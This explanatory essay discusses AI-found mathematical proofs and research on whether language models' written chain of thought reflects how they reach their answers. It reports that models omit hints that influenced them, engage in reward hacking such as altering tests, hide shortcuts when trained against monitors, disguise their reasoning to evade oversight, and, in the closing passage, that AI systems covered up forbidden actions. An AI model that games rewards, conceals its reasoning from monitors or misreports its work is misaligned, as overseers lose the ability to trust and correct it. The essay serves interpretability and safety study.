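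Wood pointed out another way AI proofs are harder to trace. When a human author does not cite an earlier paper with a similar idea, colleagues assume the author had not read it and thought of the idea independently. OpenAI's proof did not cite several closely related works, but the model is in some sense familiar with all of them, so readers cannot tell from the missing references where its ideas came from.

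### Correct proofs that people cannot follow

Neither of these results is hard to check. Tao's verification of the Jacobian map fits on a few lines, and Victor Wang, also among the nine, thought the short argument for the unit distance result had made it easier to find people willing to go through it. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a 166-page proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It concerned a Millennium Prize problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars.

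OpenAI released the proof together with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean code compiled, and mathematicians accept that the proof is correct. But Javier Gómez-Serrano told NPR that the paper was not written for humans (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*). It does not explain which parts are important, which are routine, or how one idea leads to another. James Maynard said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it.

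They wanted an explanation of the proof, not a history of the search. A good explanation could leave out everything the AI tried, just as Tao explained the Jacobian map without knowing how Fable came to it. A full history might not help anyone understand the proof. OpenAI's roughly 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours and produced about 130 billion tokens, or pieces of text. No person could read all of that, and most of it presumably didn't lead to the proof.

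How a proof was found also matters for credit. Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge had been working on the same problem, using AI tools that included OpenAI's. Buckmaster believes that OpenAI, or its agents, knew more about their approach than the company has admitted. OpenAI has said that it began its effort after hearing rumours that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and denies using the pair's prompts or proofs. The Lean check doesn't help resolve this dispute, because the proof would compile whether or not the accusation is true. Records of what OpenAI's agents read and were told would be much better evidence.

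Mathematicians have started to rewrite AI proofs so that people can follow them. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported in November 2026 on a proof that OpenAI had released the month before. The proof shows that Landau–Siegel zeros, hypothetical exceptions that would have upset what mathematicians expect of the prime numbers, do not exist. Within weeks there were several simpler versions. Ben Green obtained one through conversations with OpenAI's model Astra and claimed no human originality for it. Tao called this version particularly elegant. Others used AI to simplify it further, and Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate, shortened it to three pages. He said the proof became shorter because he was trying to use more elementary methods.

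Each improvement of this kind makes a proof a worse guide to how the result was found. The nine mathematicians made such an improvement to the unit distance proof when they replaced its many primes with a single one, an idea Sawin had after reading the model's version. A student who learns the theorem from their paper will follow a clear argument, but not the one that first led to the result.

Bryce Kerr, who wrote another of the simplified proofs about Landau–Siegel zeros, generally does not read AI papers directly. He asks an AI to explain the main ideas, fills in the details himself, and asks it more questions when he gets stuck. He compares this to asking a human author to explain a paper. But a human author may also remember, if imperfectly, how she got the idea, while a model given only the finished paper has to work out an explanation from the text.

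## Does a language model's written reasoning determine its answer?

When a model solves a problem itself, rather than explaining a finished paper, it usually writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the reasoning may have helped to produce the answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes this written reasoning, called a chain of thought, as a stream of synthetic text that a model emits on the way to answering a complex query. Developers train reasoning models to write such text at length, largely by rewarding correct final answers.

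A language model produces text one token (usually a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses all the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the computation on the longer text. A model asked to add 36 and 59 may first write "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1". Those tokens are part of its input when it computes the tens digit, so it can take the carried 1 from the text instead of working it out again.

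Given a question Q, a language model writes reasoning R with probability P(R | Q), then gives an answer A with probability P(A | Q, R). Changing R can therefore change the answer. But the answer also depends on Q, and the model may compute it from Q alone, in which case changing R has no effect.

### Validity, dependence and description

Suppose a model answers 95. The text before the answer may be a valid derivation of it. The answer may depend on the text, so that different text would have led to a different answer. The text may also describe what produced the answer. Any one of these can be true when the other two are false:

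| Situation | Text before the answer | Valid derivation? | Answer depends on it? | Describes what produced the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question mentions that a professor thinks the answer is 95, and the model copies the number | a correct column addition | yes | no | no |
| The model has learned a code in which two ordinal numbers give the digits of the answer | "The ninth boat left before the fifth." | no | yes | no |
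| The model memorised the sum during training | "I remember this sum from training." | no | no | yes |

In 2020 Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg distinguished plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how a model reached its output. The column addition in the table is plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg saw faithfulness as a matter of degree and warned against judging it by asking people whether an explanation looks right.

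Researchers have since used the word "faithfulness" for several different measurements. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites work by Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank in which different measures of faithfulness gave different results on the same data. Such differences are to be expected if some tests measure whether the answer depends on the written reasoning and others measure whether the reasoning mentions a known influence.

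### Changing the text

The simplest way to test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning is to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2023 with eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one test, they cut the reasoning short and made the model answer immediately. In another, they replaced a step with an incorrect one and let the model continue from there.

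Reasoning in writing changed the model's answer less than 10 per cent of the time on three of the eight tasks, but more than 60 per cent of the time on a set of algebra problems. Replacing the reasoning with a row of dots did not improve the model's answers, so the extra computation from a longer text did not by itself explain why reasoning helped. On most of the tasks, larger models depended on their text less than smaller ones did.

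If the answer stays the same when the text is cut short, the model didn't need the rest of the text, but it may still have used it. Similarly, Maria could have relied on her argument about the bulb even if her brother's word would have been enough. If the answer stays the same after an experimenter inserts a mistake, the model may have ignored the text, or it may have corrected the mistake. Reasoning models often check their own work, so the experimenter has to read what the model wrote next. If it wrote "wait, 6 + 9 is 15, not 14", it used the earlier line.

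Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, measure changes in the probability of the answer, which can reveal an effect even when the answer stays the same. Let p be the probability of the model's answer after its original reasoning, and q the probability of the same answer when an instruction tells the model to write no reasoning. Their necessity score is:

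(log p − log q) / −(log p + log q)

If p is 0.9 and q is 0.1, the score is about 0.91. If p and q are equal, it is 0. One similar score compares p with the probability of the answer after another model has reworded the reasoning, and a second compares p with the probability of the answer after reasoning of the same length about an unrelated problem.

To check the scores, Liu and colleagues trained versions of a small model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, to have known faults. One version found the correct answer in its prompt and wrote reasoning it didn't need, so its reasoning was post hoc. Another wrote its reasoning in a fixed code, so rewording should disrupt it. A third wrote reasoning about the wrong kind of problem, such as islands on a grid when asked about calendar arithmetic, so unrelated text should work as well as its own reasoning. The scores distinguished these faults, although faults that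 arise in ordinary training may be less clear-cut.

A high necessity score does not by itself show that the model usually needs its text, and the score is easy to misread when the model is nearly certain. If p is 0.99 and q is 0.90, the score is about 0.83, even though the model would give the same answer nine times out of ten without writing anything. Liu and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing each version's scores with those of the model before the special training.

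Reading the text cannot replace these tests. In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a model both a question and an answer and had it write reasoning leading from one to the other. Developers use this method to make training data. When the researchers told the model not to reveal the answer until the end, its reasoning shared fewer words with the answer, so it looked less like a justification of a known answer. But the answer influenced the writing more, as measured by how much seeing it reduced the model's uncertainty about each next token.

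### Planting a hint

In a hint test, researchers ask a model the same question with and without a hint. When the hint changes the answer, they check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint. They know the hint was one cause of the answer because they supplied it, as Maier did when he set the cord swinging.

Miles Turpin and colleagues used this approach in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, the models first saw worked examples in which the correct option was always (A). They then tended to choose (A) and to write reasoning that supported it. This and similar cues lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations for answers that followed a cue, and only one mentioned the cue.

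Those models had little or no special training in reasoning. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two that had been trained for it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They used questions from MMLU, which consists of exam questions in 57 subjects, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. Their six types of hint included a user's opinion, a visual pattern, an answer hidden in the question's metadata and a message implying that the model had obtained the answer without permission. When a hint changed the answer, Claude mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that omitted a hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned one, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

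Chen's group also trained models further by rewarding correct answers. Their reasoning mentioned hints somewhat more often at first, but the improvement soon levelled off. When the group instead rewarded a model for following hints to wrong answers, it learned to follow them almost every time, but in most of these experiments its reasoning mentioned the hints in less than 2 per cent of cases.

Young repeated the hint test on 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 answers. When a hint changed the answer, models acknowledged the hint at rates ranging from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. The rate also varied by type of hint, and was only 35.5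 per cent for consistency hints and 53.9 per cent for hints that gave someone's opinion.

These rates depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. In related work, Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that gave an opinion, one comparison found that agreement between methods was barely better than chance. A difference of a few points between two models therefore means little, but disagreements of this size could not explain a gap of 50 points.

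A keyword search found signs that the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress it in what they tell the user. A simpler explanation is that short answers leave out most of the reasoning. The search may also have counted passages that mention a hint only to dismiss it. Either way, someone who sees only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

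The rate can also vary so much within one model that a single percentage could not summarise it. Young describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. It acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones.

### Asking a question and its reverse

A model might reason differently when nobody has planted a hint, so in 2025 Iván Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning in ordinary questions. They asked models, for instance, whether one thing is larger than another, and separately whether the second is larger than the first. Models sometimes answered yes to both questions, though at most one yes can be correct, and wrote a coherent argument each time.

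One argument in such a pair must contain a false premise or a bad step. Because the researchers asked each question repeatedly, they could tell a consistent tendency from an occasional slip. They concluded that some models have a bias towards yes or no on certain kinds of question and produce whatever facts support it. GPT-4o-mini showed this pattern on 13 per cent of the pairs, Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 0.14 per cent, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 0.04 per cent when it reasoned at length before answering.

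Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore almost never failed this test, although its written reasoning left out three in four hints in Chen's experiments. These results are compatible because reversing the question reveals an influence only if that influence makes the two answers inconsistent. For example, a model that remembers which of two rivers is longer and invents an argument afterwards will answer both questions correctly and pass.

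Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Position* that many failures are hard or impossible to detect from one answer at a time. For example, a model may agree with whatever opinion a user expresses, while each of its answers looks reasonable on its own. They propose training models for consistency across related questions. Doing this with reversed questions would make the test much less informative, because models would stop answering yes to both versions even if their arguments still had nothing to do with how they chose.

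### Training the reasoning to look right

A developer might be tempted to penalise written reasoning that reveals bad behaviour. In October 2026 Google reported on a training run that put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. The model sometimes took shortcuts, a form of reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training without doing the intended task. For example, a coding model can alter a test so that faulty code passes.

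The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). During training, features of the solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26 per cent more common, while words associated with it became 61 per cent less common in the reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent. In a similar run without the pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

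If the 26 per cent rise reflects the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model took silently rose from 11 to about 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from 89 to about 80. Much of the 61 per cent fall in these words must then have come from the model using fewer of them when it did mention a shortcut. Someone who counted only the words would have thought that the model was taking fewer shortcuts.

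If a developer penalises reasoning that mentions a shortcut, a model can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by leaving it out of the text. A model that can take the shortcut without writing about it avoids the penalty and still gets the reward that the shortcut earns. This training therefore makes reasoning that mentions no shortcut weaker evidence that the model didn't use one. Suppose one solution in ten uses a shortcut, and the reasoning behind the other solutions never mentions one. Based on Google's figures, a solution whose reasoning mentions no shortcut had a 1.2 per cent chance of using one at the start of training, and a 3.9 per cent chance at the end.

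This was a small run that did not contribute to any released model, and Google compared it with only one other. But OpenAI had found something similar in 2025. *CoT Monitoring* reports that GPT-4o could detect reward hacking in a stronger model by reading its reasoning, and that this worked far better than watching only its actions. The researchers then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward. Light training this way produced better agents, but the main result, as Liu and colleagues summarise it, was that penalising "bad thoughts" led models to write harmless-looking reasoning and continue misbehaving. According to a passage thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google now avoids training against its monitors.

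Training can also make a model more likely to acknowledge what influenced its answer. In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues first taught a model to acknowledge cues that influenced it, then trained it on tasks that rewarded following such cues to wrong answers. Afterwards, 6 per cent of its responses were undetected reward hacks, compared with 88 per cent for a model that skipped the first stage. The model acknowledged the cue's influence in 8 per cent of cases before the first stage, 42 per cent after it, and up to 94 per cent after the second.

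The method makes reward hacking much easier to catch. Testing whether it also makes the written reasoning a more accurate description of the process would require counting how often the model attributes its answer to a cue that had no effect. A model that had merely learned to mention every cue would pass the hint test and still describe its own reasoning poorly.

### Is an omission a false statement?

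Defenders of written reasoning can reply that it may omit an influence without containing a false step. Suppose a user suggests option B, so the model considers B first, finds a good argument for it and stops. The suggestion changed the answer, but the model may still have reached that answer through the argument it wrote. Similarly, the shopper who compared stockings from left to right may still have chosen by quality.

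This reply works best when the hinted answer is right. If the hinted answer is wrong, any written argument for it must contain a false premise or an invalid step. If the model doesn't make the same mistake without the hint, the hint probably explains the mistake, even though the answer appears in the text to come from the evidence. The mistake may still have helped produce the answer. One test is to correct it and let the model continue. If the model then finds a new argument for the same answer, it was probably relying on the hint.

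Incomplete written reasoning is good enough for some purposes. Someone who wants to stop a model from sabotaging a program needs the reasoning to contain a sign of the plan, not everything that influenced the model. An omission is much more serious for someone checking whether a model's loan decision depended on the applicant's race, because the omitted influence is the one they want to find.

### When a model cannot answer without writing

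Most hints in these experiments are easy to use, because a model can copy an answer from the question without writing about it. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that when a problem is too hard for a model to solve without writing, the model has to do some of its reasoning in the text. They called this chain of thought as computation, in contrast to chain of thought as rationalisation.

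To test the idea, they repeated earlier hint experiments with hints that took several steps to use. The models wrote out the steps, which revealed that they were using the hints. The researchers also tried to get models to conceal their reasoning. In one experiment, a model had to solve a difficult GPQA problem in one science, such as chemistry, while making its reasoning appear to be about another, such as biology. A second model tried to detect the disguise. Neither Gemini 2.0 Flash nor Gemini 2.5 Pro could evade detection without a significant loss of accuracy.

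METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, extended this experiment to models from other developers and found that Claude and GPT models also struggled. This is stronger evidence that the text matters than an ordinary hint test provides, because the models were told to disguise the text and doing so led them to wrong answers. Emmons's group found, however, that models could learn to conceal their intentions with a lot of help, such as detailed strategies written by people or repeated practice against the monitor.

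The argument applies only to problems that a particular model can't solve without writing. Liu and colleagues chose tasks on which a small model, Qwen3-4B, was right less than 20 per cent of the time without reasoning and more than 90 per cent of the time with it. A stronger model might solve the same tasks without writing anything. Almost any current model could deduce that Maria's bulb has burned out that way, so the argument gives no reason to think that a written derivation helped the model reach that conclusion.

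The range of such problems has probably shrunk since 2025, and newer models may also be better at disguising what they write. According to thezvi's summary of Google's tests, Gemini 4 Argon can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive, though doing so still hurts its performance on hard tasks. TNW (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor when it tried to evade oversight. Cheng points out that an older model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scores higher than any current model on a benchmark of control over written reasoning. Nobody knew this when the model came out, he adds, because the benchmark did not yet exist. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers from several competing companies, had called the ability to monitor written reasoning a "fragile" opportunity and asked developers to measure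 it and publish the results.

A model may need to write text before it answers without relying on what the words ordinarily mean. Lanham's group found that dots did not help their model, but Liu and colleagues cite later work by Jacob Pfau and others, who trained models to perform as well with meaningless dots as with written reasoning. The extra tokens gave the models room for more computation, which the text did not show. A model that uses a code also needs its text, but a reader who takes the words at face value would misunderstand it. Removing the text would hurt both models, so that test cannot show whether the ordinary meaning matters. To find out, one has to reword the text or replace it with something irrelevant.

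Suppose a model gets a long addition wrong without its written steps, gets it right when the steps are reworded, and changes its answer as expected when a carried 1 is changed to a 2. That is good evidence that the written intermediate results led to the answer. But the text would be the same whether the model remembered that 6 + 9 is 15 or computed it some other way, because all the processing between one token and the next happens inside the network.

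## Can a model's internal activity show that it took the stated steps?

Researchers can record everything that happens inside a network between one token and the next, which nobody can do with a person. The recording consists of long lists of numbers, called activations, with no labels to show which of them, if any, stand for a carried 1. Researchers have to work out what the activations represent and then test whether the answer depends on them.

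### How a Claude model adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. The researchers trained a more readable network to imitate part of the model's activity. The network's units, called features, are usually inactive, and many respond to something a person can recognise, such as a number ending in 6. The researchers then traced which features influenced which others on a particular prompt.

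"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that a model added 36 and 59 along parallel paths. On one path, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. Another path uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, and leads to a feature for a sum that ends in 5. The paths join near the end of the computation. The only number within five of 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the model can get the right answer without carrying the 1.

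The model's method differed from those of the three pupils, who added these numbers by columns, rounding and memory. But when Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, its reply described adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding 3, 5 and 1. They traced the answer again in that conversation and found the same features as before, so the wording of the question had not made the model switch to column addition. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process.

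These paths come from the readable network, which is only an approximation of the model, so the researchers tested them in the model itself by suppressing features. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit path weakened, the size path stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98. The answer kept the 9 in the tens place, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The experiment is good evidence that the two paths are separate, but it doesn't confirm every detail of how the last-digit path works.

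The feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active in text that contains no sum. In one example, the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. This resembles the evidence that Evans and Davies looked for in speakers, since changing one internal state alters different performances in the same way.

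The model gave its account of carrying only after it had answered, so the answer could not have depended on that text.

### Working backwards from a suggested answer

In another case, the model did write its reasoning first. The user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model can't calculate this cosine directly, but it wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and multiplied by 5 to get 4. The cosine is about 0.76 if the angle is in radians.

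Lindsey and colleagues traced the 0.8 to the user's suggestion. The model had divided 4 by 5 to find a cosine that would lead to the suggested answer, then presented the steps in the opposite order. When the researchers suppressed the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5, the model moved away from 0.8. When they changed the user's suggestion, the model wrote steps that led to the new number. On a problem that required the square root of 0.64, which the model could calculate, it reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

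An experimenter could have detected the suggestion's influence from inputs and outputs alone, as in the hint tests. By examining the model's internal activity, the researchers also found that the suggestion entered the reasoning through a division that does not appear in the text.

In a third case, the model claimed to have used a calculator it had no access to. The researchers found no sign of a calculation and thought the model was probably guessing. But their method leaves out some of the model's activity, so they may have missed one. Failing to find a step is therefore much weaker evidence than finding one and confirming it with an intervention.

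The method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and they published the successes. They already had a good idea of what they would find in the cosine problem. They also could not explain why the model used the suggestion at all, because their method takes as given which earlier tokens the model draws information from.

### Reading an answer before the reasoning

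If a model has settled on an answer before it writes any reasoning, a researcher may be able to detect the answer in its activations. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tried this with five small models, two from the Gemma 2 family and three from the Qwen 2.5 family. They used four kinds of yes-or-no question:

- **Anachronisms:** does a sentence contain something from the wrong period, such as an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima?
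- **Logical deduction:** does a conclusion follow from statements about, for example, the order of three books on a shelf?
- **Social judgement:** is an action acceptable?
- **Sport:** is a sentence about sport plausible?

Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the activations at the colon. They took 500 questions for each task and averaged the activations separately for the questions that the model went on to answer yes and those it went on to answer no. The difference between the averages gives a direction, w:

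w = average for yes − average for no

This is a simple kind of probe, a tool for reading information from activations. The researchers scored each of 500 new questions by how closely the model's activations on it pointed in the direction w. They used a statistic called AUC to measure how well the scores predicted the model's final answers. AUC is the probability that a random question the model answered yes has a higher score than a random question it answered no, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

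| Task | AUC across the five models | Average change in accuracy from writing (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Social judgement | 0.993 to 0.998 | −0.2 |
| Anachronisms | 0.988 to 1.000 | +1.2 |
| Sport | 0.808 to 0.961 | +9.4 |
| Logical deduction | 0.688 to 0.878 | +9.7 |

On the first two tasks, the researchers could nearly always predict the answer before the model had written a word, and writing made little difference to accuracy on average. On logical deduction, the answer was much harder to predict, and writing improved accuracy the most. Gemma 2 9B gained the most, rising from 65.4 to 89.6 per cent. Cox and colleagues conclude that models often work out the answers to these problems while writing.

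Comparing tasks supports this, but comparing models does not. On logical deduction, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from writing out its reasoning and also had the highest AUC, 0.878. Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the lowest, 0.688. It was right only about 62 per cent of the time with or without reasoning, so it may often have been guessing, and no probe could predict a guess that the model had not yet made. A low AUC therefore does not always mean that a model reached its answer by writing.

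The researchers also replaced the written reasoning with dots for 50 correct answers from each model on each task. In 18 of the 20 model-task pairs, at most 20 per cent of the answers changed. On logical deduction, two of the Qwen models never changed their answers, although the probes had predicted those models' answers poorly. These models may have worked out the answer from the question when they had to give it, without having settled it at the colon or needing the written reasoning.

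An answer that is predictable in advance can still change. When the researchers edited the reasoning so that it implied the opposite answer, the models changed 52 to 78 per cent of their answers about anachronisms, the task on which the probes were almost perfect. Similarly, a mathematician may be convinced of a theorem before she proves it, but abandon it if trying to prove it leads her to a counterexample.

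A successful probe does not show that a model has already decided, either, because the activations at the colon also contain information about the question. A probe might detect that an iPhone does not belong in a wartime scene, which would be enough to predict the model's answer when there are only two options.

### Pushing a model towards an answer

To find out whether the direction w affected the answer, Cox and colleagues used a method called steering. While the model wrote, they added a multiple of w to its activations x at every token:

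new x = x + αw

A positive α pushes the model towards yes and a negative α towards no. For comparison, the researchers also pushed it equally hard in random directions at right angles to w. Steering along w changed more answers than the random pushes did in every model and task. The random pushes also changed some answers, and strong ones changed about half, as one would expect if the model could no longer reason and was guessing. Random pushes changed the fewest answers in the two largest models, so the difference was clearest there.

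The researchers then examined the reasoning that accompanied wrong answers produced by steering and found two kinds of failure they had predicted. In the first, called confabulation, the model writes a false premise that supports the answer. In one question, Mya finished a golf tournament below Ada, Mel finished above Ada, and the model was asked whether Ada finished first. One model correctly answered no before steering, but under steering it wrote that Ada had finished above both of the others and answered yes. In the second, called non-entailment, the premises are true but do not support the answer. For example, a model correctly repeated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then said that this was implausible.

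Many of the wrong answers had both faults. The researchers had another model, GPT-5-mini, classify the reasoning in a random sample of 200 texts. It labelled 47 as confabulation, 40 as non-entailment and 108 as having both faults. Steering therefore produced incoherent reasoning more often than a neat argument for the wrong answer. When GPT-5-mini classified the same texts again, it gave the same label in 81.5 per cent of cases.

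The confabulated arguments are the most relevant to whether a derivation shows how a reasoner reached a conclusion, because their conclusions follow from what the model wrote. A reader who checked only the logic would find nothing wrong, but the researchers know that the answer changed because they pushed the model towards the new one.

However, steering may have changed the answer by changing a premise. If it made the model write the false premise that Ada had beaten Mel, and the model then inferred from this that Ada came first, the model did follow its written steps. Cox and colleagues reply that in cases of non-entailment the answer changed even though the premises stayed correct, so steering does not have to act through the text. But they kept steering the model while it wrote its answer, which could have changed the answer directly. They acknowledge this and suggest that steering stop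 before the model states its answer.

The five models are small, have no special training in reasoning, and answered only questions with two possible answers. The researchers also tested a reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B. Except on anachronisms, its answers were much harder to predict from its early activations, and steering along w worked hardly any better than steering in a random direction. Reasoning models may depend more on what they write, or this method of steering may not work on them.

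### Swapping one step of a derivation

Steering pushes a model towards a whole answer. Testing whether the model followed a particular derivation requires changing a single step and checking whether the rest of the reasoning responds correctly. Researchers do this with causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a step of the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*).

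Suppose we give a model Maria's three premises about the dark hall, and it answers that the bulb has burned out. Her derivation reaches line 4, "the switch is off or the bulb has burned out", before the conclusion. The test would go as follows:

1. Find the part of the model's activity that supposedly represents line 4.
2. Give the model a second problem with a different line 4, and record the same part of its activity.
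3. Run the first problem again, but replace that part with the recording.
4. Work out what the derivation implies if line 4 changes in the same way, and compare this with the model's answer.

The second problem could have three premises: if the hall is dark, either the switch is off or a fuse has tripped; the hall is dark; and no fuse has tripped. It follows that the switch is off.

| Problem | Line 4 | Remaining premise | Conclusion |
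|---|---|---|---|
| First | The switch is off or the bulb has burned out | The switch is not off | The bulb has burned out |
| Second | The switch is off or a fuse has tripped | No fuse has tripped | The switch is off |
| First, with line 4 from the second | The switch is off or a fuse has tripped | The switch is not off | A fuse has tripped |

If the model follows the derivation, it should now answer that a fuse has tripped, which is not the right answer to either original problem. If its answer doesn't depend on line 4, it should still answer that the bulb is at fault. If the recording contained the second problem's answer instead of its line 4, the model should answer that the switch is off. Researchers repeat such swaps with many pairs of problems and report the interchange-intervention accuracy, which is how often the model gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

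Lindsey and colleagues did a simpler swap. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this in two steps, from Dallas to Texas to Austin, or it could have memorised the link between Dallas and Austin. The researchers suppressed the features for Texas and activated features for California, which they had found by giving the model the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas. The model then answered "Sacramento", the capital of California.

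Sacramento is also the answer to the question about Oakland, so moving the answer itself would have had the same effect. The researchers made this explanation less likely by moving only the features for California, and they had chosen their labels before measuring any effects. Suppressing the features for Dallas weakened those for Texas but had little effect on the features for naming a capital. These results are good evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step. But the researchers also found direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step derivation describes only part of how the model reached its answer.

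### When several explanations pass the same test

A network can pass a swap test for more than one algorithm. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute "exactly one of A and B is true". One way is to check that A or B is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check whether A is true without B and whether B is true without A. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for the researchers to examine every group of neurons. They tested two candidate algorithms, and both passed the swap test perfectly. Each also passed in several parts of the network.

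Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. That doesn't help someone who wants to know which steps the network took, because the two algorithms have different steps. They also discuss using stricter criteria or requiring several kinds of evidence for the same explanation.

A swap test needs a map that translates between the network's activity and the steps of the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues proved more generally that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if there is no limit on how complicated the map can be. One assumption is that different inputs leave different patterns of activity. Roughly, the map can then identify the input from the pattern, compute line 4, and translate the result into activity that produces the required answer. The network can therefore pass the test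 whether or not it computes line 4 itself. Anderson's mimic, which also relied on translating states back and forth, raised a similar problem for theories of mental images.

The researchers showed that this can happen in practice, using sentences like "When Ann and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Ann". With a complicated enough map, untrained language models with random weights matched an algorithm for this task on 100 per cent of swaps, as did small trained models that could not do the task.

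Allowing only linear maps, which can do little more than rotate and stretch the activations, avoids this problem. But networks seem to store some information in more complicated ways that a linear map would miss, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. They found that as training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match. A sensible precaution is therefore to repeat the search on an untrained copy of the network. If the search finds a match there too, the match in the trained network is no evidence that it follows the algorithm.

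This objection applies less to the swap from Texas to California. The researchers trained their features to reproduce the model's activity, not to make the model answer "Sacramento", so the reasoning is unlikely to have come from the map.

### Concepts that are present but not used

Finding the same concepts behind a model's reasoning and its answer might seem to show that the reasoning led to the answer. In September 2026, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, tested this idea on five models and four sets of questions. Each model answered once directly and once after writing out its reasoning. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into features, to identify the concepts active at each answer. They then removed the concepts that the two answers shared and measured how far the probability of the direct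 answer fell:

Δp = probability before removal − probability after removal

The two answers generally had many concepts in common. These shared concepts mattered as a group, since removing them reduced the probability far more than removing the same number of other concepts at random. Some of the important shared concepts never appeared in the written reasoning. The amount of overlap was a poor guide to how much the shared concepts mattered, as above-median overlap raised the chance of an above-median Δp only from 50 to 54 per cent.

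A large Δp shows that the model used the removed concepts to answer, but not that it followed the steps in its text. Wang and colleagues treat a large Δp as evidence that the reasoning is faithful. But if a model works out its answer from the question alone and ignores everything it has written, it may well use the same concepts with and without the written reasoning. Removing them would then sharply lower the probability of the answer. To show that the model followed its written steps, one would have to change a step or the corresponding internal state.

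### How far do researchers trust these tools?

The two best-known interpretability teams have become less ambitious about explaining whole networks. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering towards more practical problems. A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts and explaining how the parts interact. It now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

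One reason is that written reasoning may become less informative as models improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. People investigating these incidents often need to know what led a model to act as it did, and the model's own explanation may be wrong.

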